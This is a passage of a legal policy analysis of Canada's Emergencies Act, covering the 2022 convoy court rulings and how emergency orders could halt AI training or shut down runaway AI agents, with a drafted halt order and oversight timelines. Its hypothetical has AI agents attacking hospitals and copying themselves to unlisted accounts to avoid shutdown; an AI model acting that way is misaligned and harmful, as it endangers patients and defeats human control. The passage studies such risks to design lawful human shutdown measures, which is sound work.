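The freezes can't have had much to do with reopening the border, because all six blocked crossings were open by 16 February. Reevely reported in *‘We now have the tools to follow the money’* that Freeland did not announce until the next day that firms had begun freezing accounts.

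The freezes may have helped end the protest in Ottawa. In its chronology, the appeal court described the freezes and then wrote that the protests lost momentum "from that point on" as people began to leave. But police also began making arrests and removing vehicles on 17 February. A trucker who left on 18 February might have been worried about his savings, jail or losing his truck. The freezes could also have frightened many people whose accounts the banks never froze, and nobody can count those people.

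How much the Economic Order added to existing law is also uncertain. Jacques told the committee that provincial courts could already freeze money under the Criminal Code, although the federal government could not. Another official, quoted on openparliament.ca, agreed that the courts were always available and said the order let the RCMP share information with firms and let the firms act on it. The order's main advantage was therefore speed, because firms could freeze accounts without a court order.

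### Why the reporting was an unreasonable search

Section 8 of the Charter protects people against "unreasonable search or seizure". The appeal judges owed cabinet no deference on the law under this section, because Canadian courts decide constitutional questions for themselves.

The government conceded that the information-sharing rules authorised searches, since people reasonably expect their financial records to be private. It argued that the searches were reasonable because the Economic Order was a temporary administrative measure to persuade people to go home, and courts judge administrative searches less strictly than those in criminal investigations.

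The court found that the Economic Order could not be separated from the criminal offences in the Regulations. Everything that made someone a designated person was also an offence punishable by up to five years in prison. A bank that reported a customer was therefore giving police possible evidence of a crime, and nothing in the Economic Order stopped the police from using it in a prosecution. The Department of Justice Canada had read the rules in much the same way. It said the RCMP could keep using the information after the emergency, but would need to take care when using it in unrelated investigations because of section 8.

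Canadian courts presume that a search without a warrant is unreasonable, so the government had to justify these searches. The judges found several faults in the scheme:

- No judge or other neutral person approved a disclosure beforehand.
- A firm needed only "reason to believe" that property belonged to a designated person.
- Firms had no reliable way to identify the right people.
- People had no way to challenge their designation or the disclosure of their records.

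The government replied that "reason to believe" was an objective standard. The judges considered it too low for such private information. The French text of the Economic Order supports their concern because it does not mention a reason. It requires a firm to report that it *believes* the property belongs to a designated person. In the earlier Federal Court ruling, Richard Mosley also relied on the evidence of an RCMP superintendent, who confirmed under cross-examination that the force had required only belief.

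The judges called it "troubling in the extreme" that firms might have had to rely on news stories and social media. They also held that the Economic Order had effectively made the firms agents of the RCMP, so the government could not avoid the Charter by having a bank search the records for it.

A government can still justify limiting a Charter right under section 1 if it shows that its aim was pressing, that the measure was rationally connected to that aim, that the measure limited the right as little as reasonably possible, and that the benefits were in proportion to the harm. The court accepted that the aim was pressing and described the protests as a crisis with "the potential to escalate into serious violence". That description may help the government at the Supreme Court, though the Act requires more than a potential for violence to justify a declaration.

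The government failed to justify limiting the right because it could have limited it less. The judges suggested barring police from using the information in prosecutions, or requiring a court's permission first. Cabinet could also have set a higher standard of suspicion, given firms reliable information about their customers, required approval before anyone shared records, or created a way to appeal.

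The government's best answer is that such safeguards take time, which is scarce in an emergency. But the RCMP gave firms information about only 57 or so people and entities, and a few judges could probably have reviewed that many names in a day or two. Prior approval therefore seems to have been practical in 2022, though it might not be in an emergency that required checks on thousands of people at once.

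### Why the freezing was not a seizure

Mosley had held that freezing an account was a seizure, because most people would think the government had seized their money if it stopped them from using it. The appeal court disagreed because section 8 protects privacy rather than property as such. Under earlier Supreme Court decisions, taking or holding property counts as a seizure only if it also affects privacy in the course of an investigation.

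The court considered the freezing rule separately from the disclosure rules. A freeze stopped people from using their money for a short time, but it did not in itself reveal their records to anyone or help police investigate them. The freezing rule therefore did not breach section 8.

This reasoning follows the earlier cases but is somewhat artificial. Before freezing an account, a bank had to decide that its owner was a designated person, and it then had to report that person to the authorities. For this reason, the groups that challenged the Economic Order had argued that the freezing was part of a criminal investigation. Under the court's approach, however, a future cabinet could have accounts frozen without breaching section 8 if it left out the reporting duty.

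The court held that the Proclamation was beyond cabinet's powers. Cabinet can make orders under section 19 only during a valid emergency, so the ruling still doesn't mean the freezes were lawful.

The Canadian Bill of Rights might protect property better. It also applies to emergency orders, and it protects the enjoyment of property and the right not to lose it "except by due process of law". Mosley rejected an argument that the government had to give people a hearing before the special measures took effect, because a prior hearing would defeat the purpose of emergency powers. The appeal court did not rule on the Bill of Rights. The two men in the case whose accounts the banks had frozen had not relied on it, and the parties who did lacked standing to do so. A later court could decide that people are at least entitled to a prompt hearing after a freeze.

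### Why the Regulations breached freedom of expression

The courts also found that the Regulations breached the Charter's protection of free expression, because they banned taking part in any assembly where a serious disruption was reasonably likely, not only blockades. Someone standing quietly on Parliament Hill with a sign could therefore commit an offence because of what other people nearby were doing or might do later.

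The government argued that a blockade is physical coercion and expresses nothing. The appeal court disagreed, because the Charter protects any non-violent activity meant to convey a message. The Supreme Court had said in 1989 that even illegal parking could qualify. Blocking the street in front of Parliament conveyed a message about the government's COVID-19 policies, and so did the noise, though it was unpleasant for people who lived nearby.

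That did not give anyone a right to block the street indefinitely, because the government can limit expression with good enough justification. The civil liberties groups accepted that clearing the blockades was a pressing aim and that the Regulations helped achieve it. The dispute was about whether the ban had to be so broad.

The judges thought cabinet had better options. It could have limited the Regulations to Ontario and Alberta, where the protests had been most active, and extended them later if necessary. It could also have banned creating or joining a blockade and left peaceful protesters alone.

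Nova Scotia and Ontario had already imposed similar bans. On 28 January Nova Scotia banned people from interrupting the normal flow of highway traffic, with fines of $3,000 to $10,000 for individuals and no criminal penalties. Ontario banned people from impeding access to highways and critical infrastructure. Police there could order a person to move, or to remove a truck, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the person was breaking the ban.

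The government's best argument was that police had to remove everyone from the protest sites, including people with placards, to make the sites smaller and restore order safely. Police would struggle to tow a line of trucks through a crowd of peaceful supporters. The court answered that a less restrictive measure only has to be sufficient, not equally effective. That is the correct test, but the judges gave little detail on how police could have cleared the streets while the crowd stayed. A power to order people off particular streets during the towing might have solved the problem without making it a crime to attend the protest.

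The bans on travel and support had the same fault. They covered people who went to join a protest without intending to block anything, and people who brought food or water to peaceful protesters. Under the wording of the orders, all of these people were designated persons, and banks had to freeze their accounts.

The appeal court did not decide whether the Regulations also breached the right to peaceful assembly. Mosley had found that they did not, because they applied only to gatherings likely to lead to a breach of the peace. The appeal judges thought their ruling on expression was sufficient, but said they should not be taken to agree with Mosley. The two civil liberties groups now have permission to cross-appeal, so the Supreme Court may decide the question.

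## What orders under the Act could stop an AI system

If cabinet made a valid declaration, it could order Canadian companies to turn off an AI system running in Canada. The wording of the order would depend on the kind of emergency, because each kind gives cabinet different powers. Cabinet could do much less about a system running abroad, and the Act's fines are too small to deter a large company.

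### What cabinet could order in each kind of emergency

An AI halt order might have to do one or more of four things:

- stop a training run, in which a developer builds a model by running an enormous number of calculations on data
- shut down a finished model that is already running
- cut users off from a service
- secure the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere

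Cabinet can make almost any order in a war emergency, but in the other three kinds of emergency it can make orders only on subjects the Act lists. The table shows how the most useful powers in the Government of Canada's text of the Act apply to these four tasks.

| Power | Kind of emergency | Stop training | Shut down a model | Cut off users | Secure the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the use of specified property (s. 19) | Public order | Yes | Yes | Partly, by banning the use of named equipment | Partly: cabinet can ban copying but cannot take the disks |
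| Control public utilities and services (s. 19) | Public order | Doubtful, by cutting the power | Doubtful, by cutting the power | Possibly, through internet providers | No |
| Direct people to provide essential services (ss. 8, 19 and 30) | All except war, where section 40 covers it | Yes, if the operator's help counts as an essential service | Yes, on the same condition | Possibly, through internet providers | Partly, by making engineers help |
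| Requisition, use or dispose of property (s. 8) | Public welfare | Yes, by taking the machines | Yes, by taking the machines | Only if the service depends on those machines | Yes, for copies in Canada |
| Control a specified industry or service (s. 30) | International | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the aim is to control information | Yes, though a ban on publishing them is doubtful |
| Anything "necessary or advisable" (s. 40) | War | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for copies in Canada |

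The power to ban the use of specified property is the simplest basis for a halt. In a public order emergency, cabinet could name the servers in a data centre and forbid anyone to train or run a model on them. It could also make the building a protected place and post guards there. But section 19 does not grant a power to requisition property, so the government could not take the disks that hold the model's weights.

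Section 8, which covers public welfare emergencies, has the opposite gap. It lets cabinet requisition property but does not mention prohibiting its use. This matters because runaway agents fit a public welfare emergency best. The section does list the "use" of property, which might cover telling owners what to do with their own servers, but the word appears between "requisition" and "disposition", which suggests that Parliament meant use by the government. The safer course would be to requisition the servers and have the operator turn them off.

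Cutting off a data centre's electricity would be a poor way to stop an AI system. Section 19 lets cabinet take control of public utilities and restore and maintain them, but a court might doubt that this includes disconnecting a customer. Global News' *Ottawa ‘not responsible’ for regulating AI data centre power use* reports that Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, told a Senate committee that regulating power is up to the provinces. An emergency order could temporarily override that division of powers, but cabinet must not unduly impair a province's own emergency response. If cutting the power worked, it would also stop every other customer's computers in the building. It might not work, since data centres have backup generators and some will hardly need the grid. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada data centre capacity could soar to 20 GW in planned projects* (2026) describes a complex planned for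 Olds, Alberta, with 1.4 gigawatts of its own gas-fired generation.

In an international emergency, section 30 of the Act lets cabinet control "any specified industry or service", including its equipment and facilities. Cabinet could use this power to pause every large training run in the country. But it must not use its section 30 powers for the purpose of "censoring, suppressing or controlling the publication or communication of any information".

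Whether that ban applies depends on the order's purpose. An order to stop AI agents from attacking hospitals is aimed at the attack, so it should be allowed. An order forbidding a developer to publish its weights is harder to defend, because weights are information and the ban applies whatever form the information takes. The government could argue that its real purpose was to prevent attacks, but accepting that argument would leave little of the ban, since censors nearly always have some further purpose.

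Sections 8, 19 and 40 contain no such ban. The subjects listed in sections 8 and 19 may have seemed too narrow to need one. In a war, cabinet's orders need only be "advisable", and the main thing section 40 rules out is conscription, though the Charter still applies.

### A halt order for the runaway agents

Suppose an AI company keeps its own servers in a Quebec data centre and rents computers from two cloud firms. Its AI agents are disabling hospitals in several provinces, the company cannot stop them, and cabinet has declared a public welfare emergency. An order to the data-centre operator and the cloud firms might contain the following clauses, in paraphrase.

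| Clause | What it would require | Support in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Targets | The order applies to the servers, cloud accounts and model named in a schedule. | s. 8(1)(c), property |
| 2. Disconnection | The operator must take the listed servers off the internet immediately, and the cloud firms must suspend the listed accounts. | s. 8(1)(c), and s. 8(1)(d), essential services |
| 3. Shutdown | The government requisitions the servers. The operator must save a record of what the agents were doing and then turn the servers off. | s. 8(1)(c) and (d) |
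| 4. Weights | Nobody may copy, move or delete the weights without a minister's permission. | s. 8(1)(c) |
| 5. Other copies | The cloud firms must look for copies of the agents, using a test in the schedule, and suspend any account that meets it. | s. 8(1)(d) |
| 6. Disclosure | A firm must report that it has found a copy. It may hand over a customer's records only if a judge has approved. | s. 8(1)(d) for the report; an ordinary warrant for the records |
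| 7. Other customers | The operator and the cloud firms must keep hospitals and other essential services running where they can. | s. 8(1)(d), and s. 8(1)(e), availability of essential services |
| 8. Challenges | Anyone whose account a firm suspends can ask for a review within 24 hours. | A condition on the powers above |
| 9. Payment and penalties | The government pays for the firms' work. Disobeying the order is an offence. | s. 8(1)(d) and (j) |

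Disconnection comes before shutdown because it can end the attacks fastest. Turning a server off without saving a record could also erase evidence of what the agents did and where they copied themselves.

The order has to name others besides the building's owner. The Logic reported that Bell, the telecommunications company, would supply power, cooling, fibre connections and cybersecurity at its AI data centres in British Columbia, while tenants ran their own AI hardware. A landlord in that position can disconnect a tenant's servers but may not know which program they are running. The tenant or cloud firm can often stop one program and leave the rest running. In this example, the AI company is the tenant and has lost control, so the government has to rely on the landlord.

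Clause 3 treats shutting down the servers as an essential service "of a type" that the operator is competent to provide. The 2022 precedent is towing, where HazNet's *Emergency Management's last resort* explains that the government used the Act to direct and indemnify tow-truck companies, many of which were reluctant to help after firms assisting the authorities received threats. A cloud firm would worry more about lawsuits from its customers than about threats. Section 47 protects anyone providing services under an order from being sued for damages over what they do in good faith, but leaves the government liable. That protection appears to cover honest mistakes, which the immunity clause in the 2022 Economic Order arguably did not.

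Canada's 2022 Regulations required tow-truck operators to comply immediately with requests for their services. This duty ended on the date in the request or when the emergency or the Regulations ended. An order halting an AI system would also need a condition for turning the system back on. Repairs can fail, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, so while the emergency lasted, the order could require independent testers to confirm that the repairs worked before the system was restarted.

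Orders to disclose information have the weakest legal support. Section 8 gives no power to search, and section 30 allows searches only for inquiries into matters such as defence contracts, hoarding and black markets. The government should therefore expect to need ordinary warrants for customers' records.

The same order would need changes for a training run that was only about to become dangerous. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so the order could let them save one last checkpoint and stop without losing much work. It would also have to forbid moving the checkpoint abroad, or the developer could resume training in another country the next day.

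### What the bank orders teach the drafter

In 2022 the Economic Order left banks to work out who was a designated person. JD Supra's *The Emergencies Measures Act*, a law-firm note, observed that the order's ban on dealing with people's property went further than Canadian sanctions law usually does. Sanctions are a better model for an AI halt order. The Government of Canada's (2014) regulations under the Special Economic Measures Act name their targets in a schedule. Those listed can apply to be removed, and someone with a similar name can apply for a certificate that they are not the target.

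A fixed list would not be enough on its own, because runaway agents could copy themselves to an unlisted account. Clause 5 therefore also needs a test that engineers can apply. The simplest is to compare digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from files and practically unique to each one. If a file on a cloud firm's computers has the same fingerprint as the agents' weights, it is almost certainly a copy.

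But changing one number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so the test could miss an altered copy. It could also catch innocent people, because the AI company may have sold the same model to customers who use it to answer email. The order should require a second piece of evidence before a firm suspends an account, such as traffic from that account to a hospital under attack, and an engineer should record the evidence in writing. Such evidence is a much better basis for action than the news stories that the RCMP suggested to the banks.

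The order could let a minister add accounts to the schedule as investigators find them. If a firm strongly suspected an account but could not confirm a match, it could report its suspicion without naming the customer, and the minister would decide whether to add the account. Banks did not have this option in 2022.

Clause 6 responds to what the Federal Court of Appeal called the "most egregious problem" with the Economic Order, that police could receive evidence of crimes without a warrant or other prior approval. An AI halt order could also limit the use of such evidence in prosecutions, as the court suggested. Requiring a judge's approval doesn't have to slow the shutdown, because a cloud firm can suspend an account before anyone outside the firm reads the customer's files.

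The 24-hour limit in clause 8 is short because a mistake could itself endanger people. If a firm suspended a clinic's account by accident, the clinic would need a named official with the power to restore it that day. If the official refused, the clinic should be able to ask a judge for an urgent ruling.

### If a company refuses

The largest fine for breaking an order under the Act is $5,000 in all four kinds of emergency, or $500 for less serious prosecutions. A company renting 10,000 AI chips at $3 an hour each spends $5,000 every ten minutes, so it could treat the fine as a minor cost. Even if a prosecutor could charge each day of disobedience separately, 90 days of maximum fines would total only $450,000.

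In January 2022, Nova Scotia banned highway blockades and set fines of $20,000 to $100,000 for corporations, according to the appeal court. Cabinet could not set the same fines in an emergency order because section 4 forbids orders that alter the Act.

The government might also get around the limit on fines by using the Criminal Code, which generally lets a court fine a company any amount, in place of imprisonment, for an indictable (more serious) offence unless another law provides otherwise. The company would reply that the Emergencies Act provides otherwise by setting its own maximum. The convoy rulings did not address this question.

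Prison is a more serious threat, since a person who breaks an order can receive up to five years. An executive in Toronto who told engineers to ignore a halt order would have good reason to worry, though one in California would have much less. The government could also ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to comply, because defying a judge can lead to much larger fines for contempt.

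An order to the data-centre operator would often work better than an order to the developer, because the operator has a building and staff in Canada and would lose much less by turning the servers off. If the operator refused too, someone would have to enter the building. The Act leaves provincial and municipal police under their usual control, so Ottawa could not order Quebec's provincial police to do it. Where the RCMP serves as a province's police under contract, the province generally keeps control of those officers. The federal government would need to use RCMP officers under federal control or get the province's help. It would probably also need a warrant, because section 8 gives no express power to enter premises by force.

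### Who would pay for the halt

Section 48 requires a minister to award reasonable compensation to anyone who suffers loss because of something done under the Act. For the developer in the earlier example, chip rental alone would come to $720,000 a day, or about $65 million over a 90-day declaration. The government might have to cover much of that if the halt left the developer paying for chips it could not use, and lost sales could add more.

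Cabinet can reduce compensation costs through regulations under section 49 that set maximum payments and eligibility criteria. But a person unhappy with the minister's decision can appeal within three months to an assessor, a Federal Court judge who can award more than the maximum. The Act does not expressly let the assessor ignore the eligibility criteria, so the criteria may limit payments more reliably than the maximums.

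A developer whose runaway agents caused the emergency could still apply for compensation, because section 48 covers "any person" who suffers loss. It would be odd for taxpayers to cover its lost profits, and a minister could argue that reasonable compensation is little or nothing. Cabinet could also write the criteria to exclude losses caused by a developer's own negligence. A developer would have a much better claim if it had broken no law and cabinet had stopped its training run based on a prediction.

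The data-centre operator and its other customers would have the best claims to compensation. Anyone who accepts it must give up the right to sue the government over the same events. The government then takes over any right that person had to sue someone else for the loss, so it could pay a cloud firm and try to recover the money from the AI company.

Compensation for work is separate, and the 2022 Regulations set it at the current market price for the same type of service in the area. That suited towing, but there may be no market price for having engineers search a cloud network for runaway agents overnight. An AI halt order should set an hourly rate or a way to calculate one.

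### Charter claims

Under the appeal court's reasoning on frozen bank accounts, suspending a cloud account would probably not be a search or seizure if the government saw nothing inside it. Requisitioning servers is different because they may hold private messages or patients' records, so the order should keep the disks sealed until a judge allows someone to examine them. Clause 5 also needs care, since a cloud firm that looks through customers' files on the government's instructions could be acting as the government's agent, as the banks were. A court might accept a narrow automatic check for one file more readily than a general inspection, especially if the purpose was to stop an attack rather than collect evidence.

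An order to stop runaway agents should be easy to defend against a freedom of expression challenge under the Charter, because agents that break into a hospital's systems to pass a test are not expressing anything on anyone's behalf. Shutting down a chatbot that millions of people use to write and to read about politics would raise a serious freedom of expression claim. Forbidding researchers to publish a model's weights along with their findings might also raise one.

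The government could justify such a limit if it used the narrowest measure that would remove the danger. If the danger came from a feature that let a chatbot control other computers, Cabinet could order the company to turn off that feature and leave ordinary conversation available. If the company could not separate the two, or had already tried and failed, the government would have a good reason to shut down the whole service.

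### How much AI computing is in Canada

A halt order is most effective against machines in Canada, and there are still few of them. BNN Bloomberg reported that a federal presentation from January 2026 put the country's AI data-centre capacity at about 337 megawatts. *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group figure of 300 megawatts. Neither figure shows how much of that capacity runs frontier models, the most capable ones.

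Megawatts measure the electricity that a data centre can use. *TELUS Expands Sovereign AI Data Centre Network to British Columbia* (Ashish, 2026) describes a plan for 150 megawatts and more than 60,000 AI chips by 2032. At that ratio, 337 megawatts would support roughly 135,000 chips, spread over several sites and owners.

Canadian telecommunications companies run some of the AI data centres now operating in Canada. Telus's AI data centre in Rimouski, Quebec, had sold out by May 2026, according to a Government of Canada statement (2026). Bell has opened sites in Kamloops and Merritt, British Columbia, according to a sponsored article in The Logic. Bell claims nearly 400 megawatts of committed capacity across three provinces, but that includes unfinished sites. American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google also run cloud data centres in Canada.

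Canada's data centre capacity may grow a great deal. NDTV Profit's *Carney's Push To Build Canadian Data Centers Is Running Into Backlash* reports a York University count of five operating data centres of 50 megawatts or more, with another 159 announced or under construction. The federal presentation listed over 20 gigawatts of projects, about 60 times the current capacity, although government spokespeople said companies would build much less. Bell wants to build a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Saskatchewan, which would have more than three times the total capacity the presentation counted as operating.

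The most important project for a halt order may be in Point Tupper, Nova Scotia. Global News reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has signed a 20-year lease there. The first phase would draw 95 megawatts from late 2027, and an expansion in 2028 would bring the total to 420 megawatts, more than Canada's entire AI capacity in January 2026. If the project opens as planned, a Canadian order could shut down many of a leading developer's computers, but it would not stop Anthropic from running the same models in the United States.

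For now, a leading developer would probably train its next model outside Canada, so an order to stop training would affect few of the runs that worry people most. An order under the Act could still stop agents that a smaller company ran in Canada.

The government could also make a shutdown procedure a condition of its financial support for data centres, which would let it act by contract without declaring an emergency. It has promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of computing, partly through financial guarantees and purchase agreements. Its current principles for data centres would not help. BetaKit's *Here’s how every Canadian province and territory is governing data centres* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and 21 other signatories support them, but they are not binding and deal with matters such as electricity costs, water and local benefits.

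### What an order could do about a foreign service

Canada could issue an order to a foreign AI company, but it could do little to enforce the order if the company had no people or property in Canada. The practical alternative is to give orders to firms in Canada that the company depends on.

Internet providers are the obvious companies to give orders to. In an international emergency, cabinet could control their service under section 30 and tell them to block the foreign company's addresses. The order would probably breach the ban on censorship if it was meant to stop people from reading what a chatbot wrote. Blocking agents abroad from attacking Canadian hospitals should be lawful, but it might not work for long, because the agents could route their attacks through other countries. In a public welfare emergency, cabinet would have to rely on its powers over essential services, and it is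 unclear whether blocking a website counts as providing an essential service.

An order like the Economic Order could stop Canadian customers from paying for the AI service. The Government of Canada applied the Economic Order to payment companies and to foreign banks' business in Canada, and defined "entity" to include a foreign state. Section 30 also specifically lets cabinet regulate the international side of financial activities in Canada. Stopping these payments would hurt a small company that sold mainly to Canadians, but it would do little to a global one and nothing to a free service or one that a foreign government paid for.

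The government can do more if the company has a Canadian subsidiary, since a subsidiary has staff, bank accounts and perhaps servers. In an international emergency, cabinet could take control of the subsidiary's property or even order its forfeiture. But a sales office in Toronto usually cannot switch off a model in Texas, and a court would be reluctant to punish its employees for failing to do something impossible. The parent company might still cooperate to avoid losing a major investment, such as a 20-year data-centre lease.

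Orders may be most useful when directed at an AI system's Canadian customers. If a faulty foreign AI tool were giving hospitals the wrong drug doses, cabinet could order the hospitals to disconnect it, and it would hardly matter where the model was located. In a public order emergency, cabinet's power to ban the use of specified property could cover the hospitals' own connections to the service. In a public welfare emergency, cabinet might rely on its power over the availability of essential services. Most hospitals would surely disconnect the tool without an order, however.

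None of these orders would turn off the foreign computers. Canada would need the operator's cooperation or help from the country where the computers are. Section 30 lets cabinet authorise a minister to take specified diplomatic steps in an international emergency, but a minister can ask another government for help without an emergency declaration.

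## Votes, deadlines and the inquiry that follow a declaration

A declaration takes effect on the day cabinet issues it, so cabinet could halt an AI system before Parliament debated the declaration. Votes in both Houses, a joint committee, an expiry date and a public inquiry then serve as checks on cabinet's actions. In 2022, the House of Commons vote was the only one of these checks completed before the emergency ended.

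### The votes in Parliament

Under the Act, the government must put a motion to confirm the declaration before both the House of Commons and the Senate within seven sitting days, along with the section 58 explanation and a report on its consultations with the provinces. Each House must begin debating the motion on its next sitting day. If either House votes no, the declaration ends that day, but the vote does not undo anything done earlier.

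If Parliament is on a break, it must return within seven days. During an election there is no House of Commons to recall, and the Act requires only that Parliament sit "at the earliest opportunity". Federal campaigns last at least five weeks, so a 30-day public order emergency declared early in a campaign could expire before Parliament had voted on it.

Parliamentarians can also try to end an emergency themselves. If 20 MPs or ten senators sign a motion to revoke the declaration, their House must take it up within three sitting days and vote after no more than ten hours of debate. The debate on the government's own motion has no time limit.

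On 17 February 2022 MPs began debating the government's motion to confirm the declaration. They passed it on 21 February by 185 votes to 151 (House of Commons, *Vote No. 32*, 2022). The Liberals had a minority of the seats, so they needed votes from another party. By that evening police had largely finished clearing the streets of Ottawa, so the vote came too late to affect most of what the government did with its emergency powers.

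Right after the vote, the Conservative leader, Candice Bergen, filed a motion to revoke the declaration, signed by more than 20 of her party's MPs (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #36 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*). The government revoked the declaration on 23 February, before the House sat again, and the Speaker then ruled that the motion had become void (openparliament.ca). On the afternoon of the revocation, senators withdrew their own motion during their second day of debate, so the Senate never voted on the first use of the Act (Senate of Canada, *Journals of the Senate*, 2022).

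If officials shut down runaway AI agents within three days, Parliament would probably vote mostly on a response that had already happened, as it did in 2022. A vote would matter much more for a paused training run, because the developer would still be losing money and either House could vote to end the pause.

### Who can end a single order

Parliament might accept that there is an emergency but think that one of cabinet's orders goes too far. Who can end that order depends on whether cabinet published it and when Parliament acts.

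| What Parliament wants to end | Who can end it |
|---|---|
| The whole declaration | Either House |
| One published order, between renewals | Both Houses together |
| One published order, when cabinet renews the declaration | Either House |
| One unpublished order | The joint committee, within 30 days of receiving it |

Cabinet normally has two sitting days to lay a new order before both Houses. Twenty MPs or ten senators can then force a debate on revoking or amending it, but both Houses must agree to any change. To renew a declaration, the government must name in its motion the orders it wants to keep, and either House can delete one. For example, the Senate could keep an order shutting down an AI company's servers but delete one that bans publishing the company's model weights.

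### Orders that the public cannot read

Regulations under another federal law, the Statutory Instruments Act, can exempt an emergency order from publication in the Canada Gazette, the government's official newspaper. The order then goes to the joint committee within two days instead of to the two Houses. Committee members take an oath of secrecy, must consider the order in private, and can revoke or amend it without asking either House. The Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency's final report on the convoy, *Review of the Exercise of Powers and the Performance of Duties* (2024), describes this as a power over "any order or regulation", but the Emergencies Act limits it to unpublished ones.

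Cabinet published both the Regulations and the Economic Order in 2022. It might have a better reason to keep an AI halt order secret, since the order could list vulnerable servers or describe a security flaw that the agents were exploiting. The government would still have to tell the companies what to do. Canadian law generally bars conviction for breaking an unpublished regulation unless the government took reasonable steps to inform the people affected. Cabinet also could not hide the emergency, because a declaration must describe the situation. Only a declaration of a war emergency can leave out details that would jeopardise the government's plans.

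The main weakness of this procedure is that the Act sets no deadline for creating the committee, and secret orders cannot go to the committee until it exists. In 2022 the Commons voted to create it on 2 March and the Senate on 3 March, more than a week after the emergency had ended. A secret order made on 15 February would have lapsed before the committee could read it.

### What the joint committee produced

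Perrin Beatty, who sponsored the Act, told the committee that its main role was supposed to be "continuing parliamentary oversight" during a crisis. Instead, the committee spent nearly three years reviewing an emergency that was already over. The New Democratic Party pointed out in a supplementary opinion that the committee had no earlier example to follow.

The joint committee's *First Report*, in March 2022, satisfied a deadline in the Act but said little more than that the committee had met and chosen its chairs. The committee then heard 79 witnesses. Its *Second Report* says the committee suspended its work in June 2023 until it could get the Commission's documents in both English and French, and resumed in April 2024. The committee's final report, with 21 recommendations, came out in December 2024, 22 months after the Commission's.

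Witnesses disagreed about whether two investigations were better than one. Beatty thought it would be "healthy in a democracy" if the committee and the Commission reached different conclusions. Nomi Claire Lazar, a professor at the University of Ottawa, argued that the overlap would confuse people and make the fact-finding look political. Lazar's argument seems stronger for 2022, because the committee adopted the Commission's evidence and then had to wait for it to be translated.

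The committee recommended that Parliament appoint any future committee within 48 hours of a declaration, and that it sit only during the emergency and never at the same time as the inquiry. Under those rules, a committee in 2022 would have had about a week to work. Such a committee would be much more useful during a year-long AI halt, when members could question the people testing the system and report on whether the halt was still necessary. They would need independent technical advice to do this well, but in its report the committee anticipated outside help only from lawyers.

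### How many renewals a one-year halt would need

A 365-day halt under a public order emergency, the type declared in 2022, would need 12 renewals if cabinet used the full 30 days allowed each time and each period began when the last one ended.

| Kind of emergency | Longest period | Renewals needed | Motions before each House, including the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | 90 days | 4 | 5 |
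| Public order | 30 days | 12 | 13 |
| International | 60 days | 6 | 7 |
| War | 120 days | 3 | 4 |

All four periods divide evenly into 360 days, so in every case the last renewal is needed for only five days.

To renew a declaration, cabinet must consult the provinces again, have reasonable grounds to believe that the emergency will continue, and cancel or change any order it can no longer justify. It must then give both Houses a new explanation and a report on its review of the orders. For a public order emergency, cabinet would have to do this about once a month. This frequency burdens ministers, but it suits an AI halt fairly well, because within weeks a developer might repair its security or new tests might change the estimate of the danger.

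Under these rules, an AI halt could continue for most of the summer without another vote unless someone recalled Parliament. The duty to recall Parliament applies to the original declaration but not to renewals, and the government has seven *sitting* days to present its motion for a renewal. The House of Commons usually rises in late June and returns in September. If cabinet renewed a public order emergency on 1 July, the renewal would expire before the motion was due, and cabinet could then renew it again. MPs could not easily force a vote, since the deadline for debating their revocation motions also counts only sitting days.

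### The inquiry comes after the emergency

Cabinet must set up an inquiry within 60 days of the end of an emergency, and the inquiry's report must reach Parliament within 360 days of the end. The government created the Commission on 25 April 2022, effectively the last day allowed because the sixtieth day was a Sunday. Justice Rouleau published his report 298 days later, one day before the deadline. By then the Commission had reviewed more than 85,000 documents and interviewed 139 people, according to Public Safety Canada.

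The inquiry is probably the most thorough of the Act's checks, but it depends partly on the government's cooperation. Cabinet writes the inquiry's terms of reference, which Alford (2023) called Rouleau's "marching orders from the Government". The government also voluntarily gave the Commission the information that had been before cabinet, but a future government could refuse. The government said its disclosure was only the fourth time since Confederation in 1867 that a government had disclosed cabinet secrets in similar circumstances.

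Renewing an emergency also postpones the inquiry. If an AI halt lasted a year, the inquiry could start as late as day 425 and report as late as day 725. A developer that thought the government had misread a safety test might wait almost two years from the start of the halt for an independent account of what happened.

### What the Commission recommended and what has changed

The Commission made 56 recommendations. Of these, 27 were about policing, including how forces share intelligence and request reinforcements, and 22 were about the Emergencies Act. The other seven dealt with intelligence agencies, trade corridors, social media, cryptocurrency and follow-up.

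One of the policing recommendations is that officials should summarise the views of the affected police forces in writing for the people deciding whether to declare an emergency. In an AI crisis, a similar summary of AI experts' views would be useful to cabinet.

Rouleau recommended removing the CSIS definition and reviewing the whole part of the Act on public order emergencies. Fourteen of the 22 recommendations concerned future inquiries and the evidence they would need. He wanted the government to keep a thorough written record of its decision and to give the inquiry everything ministers had received. He also wanted inquiries to have more time. iNFOnews reported that he proposed starting the 360 days when the government creates the inquiry and allowing an extension of up to six months.

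Rouleau asked the government to respond publicly within a year and to include a timetable for the recommendations it accepted. The government missed that deadline, Lethbridge News Now's *Ottawa late to respond to Emergencies Act commission findings* (2024) reported, and responded on 6 March 2024. It agreed with many of the proposals in general terms but gave no dates for amending the Act. It promised to consult provinces, Indigenous partners and others on all 22 recommendations about the Act.

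The federal government resisted a few of the inquiry's recommendations. It said that the Act already required it to consult the territories, and that future governments should decide for themselves whether to disclose cabinet secrets. Dominic LeBlanc, then public safety minister, wanted any change to the security definition to be part of "a thoughtful, more holistic" review of national security law, according to CTV News' *Federal government plans to consult widely before any changes to Emergencies Act*. In July 2024, Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024) still described the consultations as a future step.

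None of the 22 recommendations appears to have become law by late 2026. The version of the Act in force in February 2025 had last been amended in June 2023, by an immigration statute, and the CSIS definition was still in force in January 2026. The joint committee had also recommended removing that definition, and asked for a government response when it presented its final report on 12 December 2024 (openparliament.ca). The prime minister had Parliament prorogued 25 days later.

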